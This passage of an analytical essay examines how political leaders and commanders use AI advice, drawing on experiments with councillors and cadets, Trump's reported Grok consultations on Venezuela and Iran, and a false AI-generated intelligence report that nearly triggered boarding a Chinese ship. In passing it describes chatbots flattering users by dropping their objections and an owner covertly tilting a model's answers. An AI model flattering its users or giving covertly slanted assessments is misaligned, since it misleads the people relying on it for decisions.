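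When the providers were labelled A and B, between 73 and 77 per cent of councillors answered correctly. When the labels were "public" and "private", councillors' answers depended on their views of privatisation. Those whose views the numbers supported most were right 84 to 98 per cent of the time, while those whose views the numbers contradicted most were right 38 to 61 per cent of the time, which at the low end is worse than guessing.

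The researchers expected more evidence to help, so in another experiment they gave councillors one, three or five sets of results about rehabilitation after surgery, all pointing the same way. Prior attitudes mattered more as the evidence accumulated. When the private provider did better, the gap between its natural supporters and opponents grew from 28 to 50 percentage points. Most of this growth came from the supporters, who read the numbers more accurately when they had more results. The opponents disliked what the evidence showed, and more of it hardly changed their answers. When the public provider did better, the gap grew by a similar amount, but that increase could have been due to chance. The experiment therefore does not establish that more evidence made politicians more wrong.

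In Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics*, Julian Christensen, one of the researchers, says politics will probably never be based entirely on facts. The councillors and ordinary Danes gave broadly similar answers. A head of government with an AI system can order as many further analyses as she likes, but the Danish results suggest that these will make her surer of a conclusion she likes and do little to change her mind about one she dislikes.

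In the experiments in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, politicians who had to justify their evaluations relied more on their political attitudes and less on the information they were given. This weakens the case for proposals that leaders should publish their reasons whenever they override an AI, because such a rule might shift a leader's attention from whether the AI is right to how she can defend herself.

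Politicians can also accept evidence too easily. *Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* describes three experiments with 3,500 mayors and councillors in six Western democracies. The politicians gave somewhat less weight to unreliable evidence, but most still treated it as informative. When a policy was said to have a large effect, good and bad evidence persuaded them equally. More professional politicians were no better at judging the evidence. An AI analysis that predicted a large effect might therefore persuade a leader even if its methods were poor, particularly if she had no strong opinion beforehand.

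### Experts and language models in a Taiwan crisis

National security experts more closely resemble the people who advise presidents. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 107 of them to play American officials, in 21 teams, in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. An American carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels. The president's priorities were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. Teams first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. They then learned that the weapon had killed Chinese militia members, and had to plan a response to China.

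The researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulate teams in the same game. Of the 21 available actions, GPT-3.5 chose 13 about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 chose 8. Both models were more likely than the experts to tell American forces to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-3.5 was also more likely to let the AI weapon fire by itself, while GPT-4 tended to use it only for targeting. Adding the president's priorities to GPT-3.5's instructions made it fire on Chinese vessels in about 17 more games out of every 100, despite the order to avoid escalation. It may have put more weight on protecting American lives, which came first among the priorities.

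The models were poor at imitating an argument between advisers. Their simulated officials made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". A president who used these models to rehearse a debate among his advisers would have heard little dissent. Describing the officials as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices.

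OpenAI has long since replaced both models, so these results are mainly of historical interest. They also don't measure automation bias directly, because the experts and the models played separate games and no expert received advice from a model. Some teams learned that the new AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not, but the researchers could not establish that this changed the experts' choices. With only 21 teams, they could easily have missed a real effect. It would still be worrying if experienced officials paid less attention than West Point cadets to how reliable a machine was.

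### How well the findings apply to heads of government

None of these experiments gave AI advice to a minister or a head of government. Kahn and colleagues say their experiment provides the first direct experimental evidence of automation bias in a military population, and call for studies of older and more senior officers. Horowitz and Kahn chose to survey the general public partly because identifying aircraft is work for junior personnel, not for officials in the White House.

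Leaders also get much less feedback than the participants did. A cadet learned after every practice round whether she was right, so her confidence partly reflected her skill. A president's confidence may come from winning elections. If he believes he is right 90 per cent of the time, the earlier formula implies that an AI with 80 per cent accuracy will be right in only 31 per cent of their disagreements, and he will feel justified in ignoring it. But if he is actually right 52 per cent of the time, the AI will be right in 79 per cent of those disagreements. He may never discover his mistake, because he rarely finds out what would have happened if he had followed the advice.

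The participants could not choose their advisers either, and this probably matters most. Suppose a prime minister wants to impose sanctions and any one AI system has a 30 per cent chance of recommending them. If she consults five systems that reach their conclusions independently, the chance that at least one supports her is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. Real systems share much of their training data, so the true chance would be lower, but she could raise it by rewording the question. Someone who saw only the analysis she cited might think she had deferred to it. An experiment that assigns one adviser to each participant cannot detect this kind of selective adherence.

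The effect of public stakes is harder to predict. The cadets earned a little course credit for taking part and lost nothing by being wrong. A leader whose career or country is at risk might check the advice more carefully but would also have stronger reasons to want a particular answer. The Danish and Dutch studies suggest that wanting a particular answer can affect judgment even when nothing depends on it.

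If these findings carry over, automation bias should be most common on technical questions where a leader has no firm opinion and little ability to check the advice, such as how quickly a port could unload supplies. Selective adherence seems the greater risk on questions that divide parties, such as whether to go to war. Researchers could test this by having serving legislators or former ministers play through a crisis with several AI advisers, some of which give wrong advice, and recording which ones they consult before deciding.

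## Trump, the Grok chatbot and the warnings on Iran

Two press reports from 2026 about Donald Trump provide some evidence about a serving head of government. One describes him questioning Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok, about Venezuela a few weeks before American forces captured the country's president. The other describes the warnings his own officials gave him before he attacked Iran. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and no transcript of either conversation is public.

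### The Grok session

In December 2025, seven months after leaving the government, Musk came to the Oval Office for a secret meeting. *What Trump Has Built*, a Time profile (Cortellessa, 2026), revealed that Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy. American forces were already firing missiles at Venezuelan boats that Trump said were smuggling drugs. He asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok replied that Maduro was repressive and deeply unpopular and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate.

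In a passage reproduced in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026), Time attributes that reply to one official who was present. It cites "officials", in the plural, for what happened next. American forces seized Maduro on 3 January 2026, people celebrated in the streets, and Trump "came away thinking Grok was ingenious".

Grok's forecast of celebrations in Venezuela was easy. Maduro had claimed victory in a 2024 election that most outside observers thought he had lost, and millions of people had left the country under his rule. If any well-informed person would have put the chance of celebrations at 95 per cent, a correct answer is hardly evidence that Grok knows more than a junior diplomat. The word "many" also made the forecast easier to get right, because even a small share of nearly 30 million people is many.

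Accounts of the celebrations differ. IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats* cites a Euronews report that Venezuelans celebrated in large numbers across the country, while two Democratic congressmen who later wrote to Trump mentioned only exiles in the United States. ARY News' *Musk reshares AI-generated Venezuelan celebration clip after US military operation* (2026) reports that one popular video of Venezuelans weeping with gratitude was AI-generated, and that Musk was among those who shared it. There is no sign that the clip influenced Trump, but a leader who uses social media to check an AI's forecasts may be relying on other AI output.

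Trump's reported question also left out the harder issue of who would run Venezuela afterwards. Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took power. In October 2026 Venezuelans were still waiting for a free election, according to The Daily Beast's *Jaw-Dropping Way Trump, 80, Got Talked Into a War Is Leaked*. An intelligence agency asked about Maduro's capture would normally have covered the succession without being told to, while a chatbot is more likely to answer only the question it gets.

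There is no evidence that Grok changed Trump's decision. His administration had doubled the reward for Maduro's arrest to $50 million in August 2025, and by December it had imposed a maritime blockade and designated Maduro's government a terrorist organisation. El Español's *Trump preguntó a Grok, la IA de Musk* (2026) claims that a special forces exercise Trump watched in June 2025 was a rehearsal for storming Maduro's bunker, but it names no source. It also points out that, by Time's account, Grok did not recommend the capture. Trump was clearly moving towards action before he asked Grok, though the answer may have removed a last doubt.

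### The warnings on Iran

Less than two months after Maduro's capture, Trump was considering an attack on Iran, a much larger operation. Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026) retells the Wall Street Journal's August 2026 account of the deliberations. Senior aides and Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, told Trump that Iran was at its weakest in decades, giving him a rare chance to dismantle its nuclear programme. A few days before the attack, Trump summoned Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, and asked her whether attacking was the right move.

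People familiar with the meeting told the Journal that Gabbard was much more cautious. She warned that killing Iran's supreme leader could bring in a harder-line government that was more willing to seek nuclear weapons. Iran would probably try to close the Strait of Hormuz, through which a fifth of the world's oil and gas trade passes, and would strike American forces and allies across the Middle East. Senior officers warned of casualties and strained stockpiles. JD Vance, the vice-president, argued that a negotiated deal would cost less than a war, according to Güngör (2026), summarising the same report for the Anadolu Agency. Trump reportedly responded to worries about munitions and an overstretched force by saying that the military could "handle any problems".

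Trump attacked Iran on 28 February. The bombing killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who was succeeded by his son Mojtaba. Trump had said the war would be over within six weeks. Nearly six months later, the Revolutionary Guards still controlled Iran and were still attacking ships in the strait, and 18 American service members and an estimated 3,000 Iranians were dead. An interim truce in June had not led to a settlement. Eric Brewer, a former national security official, told the Journal that "this was all predictable and predicted," NDTV reports.

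That verdict should be discounted somewhat, because the Journal's sources spoke after the war had gone badly, when anyone who had been in the room had good reason to remember being cautious, especially a vice-president with a future in politics. Still, someone probably did raise the warnings, since analysts had for decades expected Iran to threaten the strait in a major war.

Trump did consult his intelligence chief, but he treated the answer, which he did not want, as advice and overrode it with his own judgement. He had some grounds for doubting the pessimists. When he bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, many commentators expected a regional war, but Iran fired missiles at one American base in Qatar and left the Strait of Hormuz open. In 2026, however, he was threatening the regime's survival, so its earlier restraint was a poor guide to how it would respond.

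By August the war had helped push Trump's approval ratings to the lowest of his presidency, and some Republicans blamed it for their party's sweeping losses in the November midterm elections, according to KSL's *The Latest*. It is hard to say how much the override added to this political damage, because voters could see the price of fuel for themselves and the Journal's story appeared after most of the damage was done.

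### Selective adherence and its rivals

Trump praised an answer he liked from Grok and went ahead on Iran despite unwelcome warnings from people. This fits selective adherence, which researchers had found in experiments with Danish councillors. But the two episodes differ in both the source of the advice and whether Trump liked it, so on their own they can't show whether he prefers agreeable advice or advice from machines.

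The Iran case helps a little, because people gave him advice on both sides.

| | Advice that suited Trump | Advice that did not |
|---|---|---|
| From a machine | Grok on Maduro: he praised it | No known case |
| From people | Netanyahu and senior aides on Iran: he did as they urged | Gabbard, Vance and some officers on Iran: he overrode them |

The bottom row supports selective adherence, since a general preference for machines cannot explain why Trump sided with one group of people against another. The empty cell matters most for AI. If Trump had received a prediction from Grok in December that Maduro's capture would leave the old regime in charge, his reaction would have shown whether he accepts unwelcome analysis from a machine.

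Even the bottom row has other explanations. Unlike the Danish councillors' questions, the one about Iran had no right answer that anyone could look up in February 2026, and a president may honestly find one forecast more convincing than another. He may also have been overconfident after Venezuela. Time argues that the January operation there persuaded him that bold moves work where caution has failed, according to RTVI's *Трамп перед захватом Мадуро встретился с Маском и советовался с Grok* (in Russian). If so, he might have dismissed the same warning from anyone, including Grok.

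Trump treats some other unwelcome information the same way. A few days after he publicly urged American communities to welcome data centres, he saw polls showing that voters worried about AI taking jobs, raising costs and escaping human control. He ignored them, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal's *Трамп радився з нейромережею Grok перед арештом Мадуро та назвав її геніальною*, again summarising Time. Sources told the magazine that he is used to causing outrage and then seeing everyone come to agree with him. A leader with that experience may be discounting objections whatever their source.

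How Trump gave credit afterwards is more telling. It is sensible to trust an adviser more after a correct forecast, but on any fair scoring Gabbard had earned more credit than Grok. Her forecasts were harder, and by August events had borne out most of them. No report describes Trump calling her ingenious, and she had left her post by the time the Journal's story appeared.

### What the dismissals of 2025 taught other advisers

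The officials who warned Trump about Iran had seen others lose their jobs after unwelcome assessments. In March 2025 he invoked an eighteenth-century law to deport Venezuelans, claiming that Maduro's government directed the gang Tren de Aragua. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the intelligence agencies' joint estimates, concluded in April that the government probably did not direct the gang. In May, soon after that assessment became public, Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chairman, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof.

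In the second case, Trump said that the June 2025 bombing had obliterated Iran's nuclear sites, but a preliminary report from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency suggested it had delayed the nuclear programme by only a few months. In August Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, dismissed the agency's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse.

The administration did not present either dismissal as punishment for an assessment. Gabbard's office said she was ending the politicization of intelligence, and the Pentagon cited a loss of confidence in Kruse. The agency had also rated its early findings as low-confidence. But analysts deciding what to write next can see that the dismissals followed the assessments, so a dismissal can put indirect pressure, in Rovner's sense, on every office in the building.

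This makes the remaining advice harder to interpret. Suppose that half of all proposed attacks would go badly and that analysts judge them correctly 80 per cent of the time. If analysts speak freely, an attack they endorse has a 20 per cent chance of going badly. If half of those who would have objected endorse the plan instead because they fear for their jobs, that chance rises to 40 per cent. An attack that an analyst still objects to has the same 80 per cent chance of going badly as before. Fear therefore makes approval less reliable without making objections less reliable, so a leader who has frightened his analysts should pay particular attention to those who still object.

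By that reasoning, Gabbard's warning deserved a lot of attention. She had dismissed the council's leaders herself. In June 2025, when a reporter reminded Trump of her testimony that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, he said he didn't care what she had said. She apparently warned him anyway, so the dismissals had not silenced the most senior officials. They may have had more effect lower down, where an analyst can soften a paragraph without anyone noticing. They may also have kept objections private. The public learned of these warnings six months too late, and Malis expects a leader with a fixed preference to ignore private objections.

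### De Waal's memo

Sam Altman has warned of a different danger, that leaders will trust AI too much. Speaking in Washington in 2025, he worried that AI models could "accidentally take over the world" without any malice, because leaders, including a president, might rely on a future ChatGPT so heavily that they could not decide without it. Alex de Waal, a researcher on conflict and famine at Tufts University, cited the remark in the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* and decided to see what an AI's advice to a president would look like.

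He asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for a 2,000-word memo from the national security adviser to the president, using only material public by 26 February 2026, two days before the attack. The memo was to set out the possible outcomes of joining Israel in an attack that began with killing Iran's supreme leader, including how Iran might retaliate. Claude produced it in about four minutes.

| Scenario | Probability in the memo |
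|---|---|
| Rapid political collapse in Iran | 10–15% |
| Prolonged regional war | 40–50% |
| Stalemate, with hardliners consolidating power | 35–45% |
| A deal with factions of the Revolutionary Guards, as in Venezuela | Close to zero |

The memo predicted that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz without waiting to see how the fighting went, and would strike American and Gulf facilities. Even its optimistic scenario began with a crisis in the strait. The memo also warned that Israel would accept a long war of attrition that the United States could not sustain, and it urged the president to weigh sanctions and covert sabotage first.

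That is close to what happened, but de Waal ran the test after the war had begun. He confirmed that all the memo's sources dated from before the cut-off, but the model may still have known about later events, from its training or from a search, and picked the older sources that had turned out to be right. His prompt also contained some hindsight. It specified that the attack would open with the killing of the supreme leader, and it asked for the risks of retaliation, so it is not surprising that the memo was full of retaliation.

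He also reports only one run. Another run might have put the chance of collapse at 30 per cent, and a prompt from an official who favoured the attack might have produced a more optimistic memo. The probabilities are also hard to score because the scenarios overlap. By August 2026, Iran was in both a prolonged conflict and a stalemate with hardliners in charge.

A better test would use a model whose training ended before the war, cut off its web access, and run several versions of the prompt dozens of times, including some that asked for the best case for attacking. It would also need a crisis that ended differently, such as the June 2025 bombing, after which the strait stayed open, to check whether the model forecasts a closure in both cases.

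Even if the memo was as good as it looks, it would have added little, because Gabbard had already told Trump about the strait, the strikes on American forces and the harder-line successor. The Journal's report suggests that Trump had a good forecast. De Waal writes that he does not know what Marco Rubio, Trump's national security adviser, recommended or whether Trump took any notice.

A president could also have believed every number in the memo and still attacked. If the chance of a rapid collapse is 10 to 15 per cent and every other outcome is a loss, the attack is worthwhile only to someone who values that collapse at about six to nine times the loss. Trump had heard that success would secure his legacy, and he may have valued a collapse that highly. The memo could at least have shown him that the decision to attack depended on this valuation.

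Neither of Trump's decisions looks much like the one Altman fears. On Iran he ignored expert advice, and on Venezuela he seems to have found an AI whose answers matched his own view. A president who enjoys asking an AI about his legacy has not yet lost real authority to it, as he would have if he could not decide without it. Time describes Trump as increasingly in thrall to technology executives, but it also says they are courting him, which suggests that he still holds the power to decide.

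### A way round the official advisers

When a president asks the National Intelligence Council a question, several agencies argue over the draft and record their disagreements, and dozens of people learn the question and the answer. If he then acts against the assessment, some of those people can tell Congress or a newspaper. A chatbot on somebody's phone answers in seconds. No agency adds a dissenting footnote, and a president who dislikes the answer can rephrase the question.

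A second forecast gives Trump more discretion. A president who rejects his agencies' only forecast has to explain why, at least to the people in the room. If he has two, he can say that the analysts disagree, which is much more comfortable. Like McNamara with his analysts, he then depends less on what his subordinates propose.

A second, independent source of analysis would sometimes help a president. It might have helped Barack Obama over Afghanistan, or exposed the CIA's mistake about arms shipments through Cambodia sooner. The benefit depends on the source being independent of both the intelligence agencies and the president's own wishes, and a private chatbot may not be independent of those wishes.

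Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to one of its models because it flattered users too much. If a chatbot drops its objections to agree with the user, its approval becomes less reliable, as does the approval of analysts who are afraid to disagree. The way a president asks a question can easily reveal the answer he hopes to hear, and several hours of questions about his own legacy would give a chatbot plenty of clues. Without the wording of Trump's questions, it is impossible to tell whether Grok flattered him.

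Grok's owner can also shape its answers. House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) recount in a letter to Trump that Musk altered Grok in July 2025 to make it less "politically correct", and that it soon praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". That change was crude enough for everyone to notice, but a small adjustment that made Grok's assessments of military action slightly more optimistic, or its criticism of a country where Musk does business slightly milder, could go unnoticed for years.

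There is no evidence that Musk shaped the answer on Maduro. The two men had traded public insults in 2024, but most chatbots would probably have described Maduro as unpopular, because most of their training data does. The letter stresses Musk's business interests in China, one of Maduro's closest allies, but those would have given him a reason to want a kinder answer. Musk's presence in the room is more worrying than any hidden instruction, since he could suggest questions and explain away a disappointing reply. An intelligence officer who brought his own product to a briefing and stayed while the president tried it would at least have to declare an interest.

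A government-owned chatbot won't necessarily give answers that please the leader either. In September 2026 Trump launched America.gov, a government website with a chatbot. The Daily Beast asked it whether he had won the 2020 election, and it replied that Joe Biden had. But that question has a certified result that any system can look up. There is no such record of how foreigners will react to an invasion, so flattery or a biased instruction is much harder to detect in an answer about that.

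### The request for the records

On 28 October 2026 Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, asked Trump to preserve every prompt that he and his staff had given to chatbots for official work, along with the replies. Their letter names Grok, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. They argue that the prompts and replies belong to the United States under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which covers documents that a president or his staff create or receive as part of their duties.

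The House Democrats also wanted a closed briefing by 11 November on ten subjects, including any use of chatbots in front of outsiders such as Musk. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records* lists others, such as whether companies can keep White House prompts or use them to train models, and what stops staff from entering classified information.

The letter is partisan, dates from the week before an election, and claims more than the evidence supports. It tells Trump that he "consulted Grok—but not Congress" about the deployment to Venezuela, although Time reported only a question about how Venezuelans would react. It also cites a false AI-assisted intelligence report about a Chinese ship, which has no established connection to Grok. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) notes that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined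 the operation against Maduro.

The request is reasonable because the prompts could settle several open questions. They would show whether Trump asked what might go wrong, how many times he rephrased a question and whether any of Grok's answers contradicted him. One unwelcome answer and a record of what he did next would fill the empty cell in the table.

A White House official told Politico that the administration keeps all the records the law requires. There is no public sign that the administration gave the briefing, and after the election it warned Democrats that their planned investigations might amount to "blatant criminality". *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both houses and will gain subpoena power when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. They may have to subpoena Musk's company, because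 nobody has disclosed whose device or account Trump used in December 2025. If it was Musk's, the White House may never have had a copy of the conversation to preserve.

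## The Pentagon's AI drive and the false report on a Chinese ship

American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an AI's conclusion, and their commanders apparently did not know that an AI was involved. Donald Trump, by contrast, knew he was questioning a chatbot when he asked Grok about Venezuela a few months earlier. Lillis and Cohen (2026), citing anonymous sources, revealed the episode with the ship for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Neither the Pentagon nor the command concerned responded to CNN's questions.

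### How a chatbot's mistake reached a boarding party

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Ynet, the analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

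Trump had gone to war vowing to keep nuclear weapons from Iran, so the report caused immediate alarm. Two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and the other two said aircraft were already in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Officials called off the operation only after checking the underlying intelligence and finding that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*).

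CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. One source called the report "entirely false", but it is unclear whether the chatbot invented the parts or misread ordinary industrial equipment that also has nuclear uses, such as vacuum pumps. A human analyst could easily have misread such equipment.

It is also unclear how high the report went. It has not been reported who ordered the preparations, or whether Trump or Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, knew about them. The case is therefore evidence about military commanders, though something similar could happen to a national leader.

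No one outside the government knows which chatbot the analyst used, either. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst supplied the secret material, but most accounts say the chatbot drew on government databases itself. A commercial chatbot could not have reached those databases, so if most accounts are right, the analyst probably used a government system on a classified network. If the analyst instead pasted intercepts into a commercial chatbot, that was also a serious security breach. Which kind of chatbot it was may matter less for accuracy. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that a former senior official told CNN the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

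### Deferring without knowing it

The analyst knowingly consulted a machine and failed to catch its mistake, which is ordinary automation bias. Defense One (2026) describes research from the Wharton business school in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results and relied on them even when they knew the results were wrong. The commanders made a different mistake when they trusted an intelligence report, as they do every day, and so followed the chatbot's conclusion without choosing to.

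Commanders cannot repeat the work behind every report, so they rely on signs that somebody has done it. A report's standard format used to be a fairly good sign, because a trained person had to spend time producing it. AI can now produce the same format in seconds, whether or not anyone has compared the sources.

Suppose that careful reports are right 90 per cent of the time and hurried ones 50 per cent. If four in five reports are careful, a commander should give each one an 82 per cent chance of being right. If AI multiplies the hurried reports until only two in five are careful, that chance falls to 66 per cent, even though each report looks as good as before. These figures are invented, but any commander who doesn't lower her trust in this situation will trust the reports too much.

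Alarming mistakes are also more likely than dull ones to reach someone powerful. The Pentagon's digital and AI office counted tens of millions of prompts in the first six months of GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform (CDAO, 2026). Suppose there were 30 million prompts and one in a million produced a false discovery as frightening as nuclear parts on a ship, for a total of 30. If analysts made ten genuine discoveries of that kind in the same period, three-quarters of the alarms reaching commanders would be false, even though the AI hardly ever made such a mistake.

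Mixing sources could make a false alarm more persuasive. A reader who sees intercepts and public records supporting the same conclusion may think two independent sources agree, when one chatbot has fitted them together. RYAN's unsourced reports could mislead Soviet leaders in a similar way.

A leader who knowingly consults an AI can at least ask for its reasons, reword the question or seek a second opinion. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compared an AI version of the National Security Council with a human one in an exercise on a Taiwan crisis. The AI consistently made a long list of recommendations on nearly every aspect of the crisis, including evacuation plans the people had not considered, while the people concentrated on the most pressing issues. Someone who knows which list came from the AI can allow for those habits, which the officers who read the ship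 report could not do.

Most of the political reasons for resisting AI also disappear when its analysis reaches a prime minister as her own military's view. She doesn't need to worry about looking weak or about the influence of the AI's owner, and she can defend her decision by saying she listened to her officers. Leaders could therefore defer to a chatbot often, even if they would never do so openly.

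Labeling AI analysis could help. A framework issued with Joe Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024 required agencies to warn readers when circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output. The word "solely" leaves a large gap, since the analyst in this case could claim to have contributed by choosing the question. The Trump administration has since revoked the memorandum, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*.

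A label may also do little by itself. The West Point cadets in the air defence experiment paid more attention to how well tested their adviser was than to whether it was an AI or a person. Once analysts use AI for most reports, most reports will carry the same warning and readers will stop noticing it. Attaching the intercept and the line of the manifest behind the conclusion would probably help more, because a sceptical officer could read them.

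### The pressure to adopt AI

The Pentagon wanted its staff to use AI for work like this. A strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, cites Trump's policy of enhancing America's global "dominance" in AI. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's summary, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the memorandum directs the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force through seven projects and demands wider access to data. The projects include agents that help manage battles and an effort to turn intelligence into weapons faster, according to the Department of War's *Release of the War Department’s AI Acceleration Strategy*.

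Hegseth made speed the measure of success. The air force's Air University quotes him as saying "Speed wins; speed dominates". He told the Pentagon's AI office to set metrics for how quickly each project was deploying AI and to report on them at least monthly. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* also describes a "30-day AI Model Parity requirement", meant to bring new commercial models into the department within a month of their release. An office could meet that deadline with an unreliable model and would miss it if it spent three months on testing.

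By the department's own figures, staff took up GenAI.mil quickly after it opened in December 2025. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* claims more than a million unique users after two months. Fortune (2026) put the total at 1.7 million on 1 September, or 57 per cent of a workforce of three million. The armed services had adopted systems analysis far more slowly.

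But these figures include everyone who has tried the platform, even people who used it only once. Even if "tens of millions" of prompts meant 50 million, the 1.6 million people who had used GenAI.mil by June would have written an average of about 31 each in six months, little more than one a week. The platform may also have had nothing to do with the false report on the ship. At its launch, the Department of War had certified it only for controlled unclassified information, which does not include secret intercepts.

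The same launch announcement claimed that checking answers against Google Search "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations", which are plausible but false answers. That may be true for public facts, but a web search would rarely show what is in a particular container. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* presents the two added chatbots as a way to get "a first, second and third opinion". But three models reading the same ambiguous manifest may make the same mistake, and a hurried analyst can stop at the first answer she likes.

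Senior officials encourage the habit. In June, Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, cited AI-drafted reports to Congress as a good use of AI. Drafting a report this way would save someone a week of tedious work, but legislators would then be reading an AI-written summary in the usual official format, much as the commanders did.

### Whether rivalry with China forces leaders to defer

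Officials justify this speed mainly by pointing to China. The strategy memorandum directs the military to build on its lead over adversaries, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, and officials told CNN that the United States could not afford to fall behind in case it had to fight China. This is a reasonable argument for buying AI and training people to use it, but it does not mean that commanders must act on an AI's conclusions without checking them.

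Whether to check depends on what the delay costs. Suppose that a report has a probability r of being right. A check always exposes a false report, but it gives a genuine target a chance s of getting away. If M is the harm from missing a genuine target and D the harm from acting on a false report, a commander should check first when

(1 − r)D > srM.

Suppose a commander receives a report that is 80 per cent likely to be right. If checking it gives a cargo ship a 5 per cent chance of escaping, she should check unless letting real nuclear parts through would be more than five times as bad as wrongly boarding a Chinese ship. If the report is of an incoming missile, checking might give the missile a 90 per cent chance of getting through. She should fire without checking if failing to stop a real missile would be at least a third as bad as firing by mistake.

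If China builds faster missiles or large swarms of drones, American crews will have less time to think, and automatic defences will become harder to avoid. But a merchant ship sailing at 14 knots covers only 14 nautical miles in an hour, and Chinese advances in AI would not change its speed. The hurry came from the American side. According to the Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI had increased the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly, and one source said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster".

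A leader can also decide in peacetime, after months of argument, which defences may fire automatically and at what. That is a political judgement about acceptable risks. Rivalry may force her to delegate some decisions to machines, but she can still choose which ones herself rather than leave that choice to an AI.

The war with Iran shows the difference between fast targeting and the decision to fight. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, Military Times reports. They use a system called Maven, which combines more than 179 data streams. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. One person reviewing 5,000 targets around the clock would have about 17 seconds for each. Unless a large staff checks the entries,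 a commander who formally approves such a list has very little real authority over what is on it.

Checking can fail at that pace. One strike hit a school in Minab because the military relied on old intelligence that did not show the school, according to preliminary findings reported by CNN. The Decoder reports that the military missed a note identifying the school, and quotes Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran the Maven project, saying that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. How much AI contributed remains uncertain, since an outdated database would have misled a human planner too.

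AI affected how many targets Trump's forces could hit after he had decided to go to war. Its speed did not make him decide, since he had days to consider his advisers' warnings.

The ship incident shows how a tactical decision can also be a political one. A local commander might see a boarding as routine, but China could have treated it as an attack. Trump would then have faced a confrontation he had not chosen, with Americans already aboard and little time to learn why. Leaders who want to keep control over the use of force therefore need to decide which tactical operations are politically dangerous enough to require their approval.

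### The agreement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, but China had not. The statement set up no inspections and did not define human control. It was still useful because each leader told both his own military and the other government that people should make this decision.

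The statement would not have prevented a mistake like the one about the ship, where people made every decision. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review went further and promised to keep a human involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions. But a human was also involved in informing the commanders about the ship. If the person informing a leader passes on an AI's conclusion without examining the evidence, human control over the final decision offers much less protection than it seems to.

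According to Kritik Bakış's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, the Pentagon maintains that AI will never dominate the decision to start a war, especially a nuclear one. The framework that came with Biden's memorandum also barred agencies from removing humans from the steps that inform and execute nuclear decisions. Its revocation removed one written safeguard, though the Pentagon's separate policy may still prohibit the same thing.

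Xi visited Washington in September 2026 with AI on the agenda. Axios reported that the American side afterwards announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI. If American troops had boarded the ship, such a channel might have helped US officials explain the mistake, as long as Beijing believed them.

### What Chinese officers write about AI in command

American officials who fear falling behind often assume that China will give machines more authority. Chinese military writing offers some support for this. After Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a leading Go player in 2016, several Chinese officers argued that AI might one day outthink human commanders. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon.

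Chinese leaders also have reason to want advice from AI because they doubt their officers. China has not fought a major war since 1979, and its military press has complained for years that some commanders cannot judge a situation, make operational decisions or handle surprises. An AI that helped inexperienced officers would be valuable, but those officers would have trouble noticing its errors.

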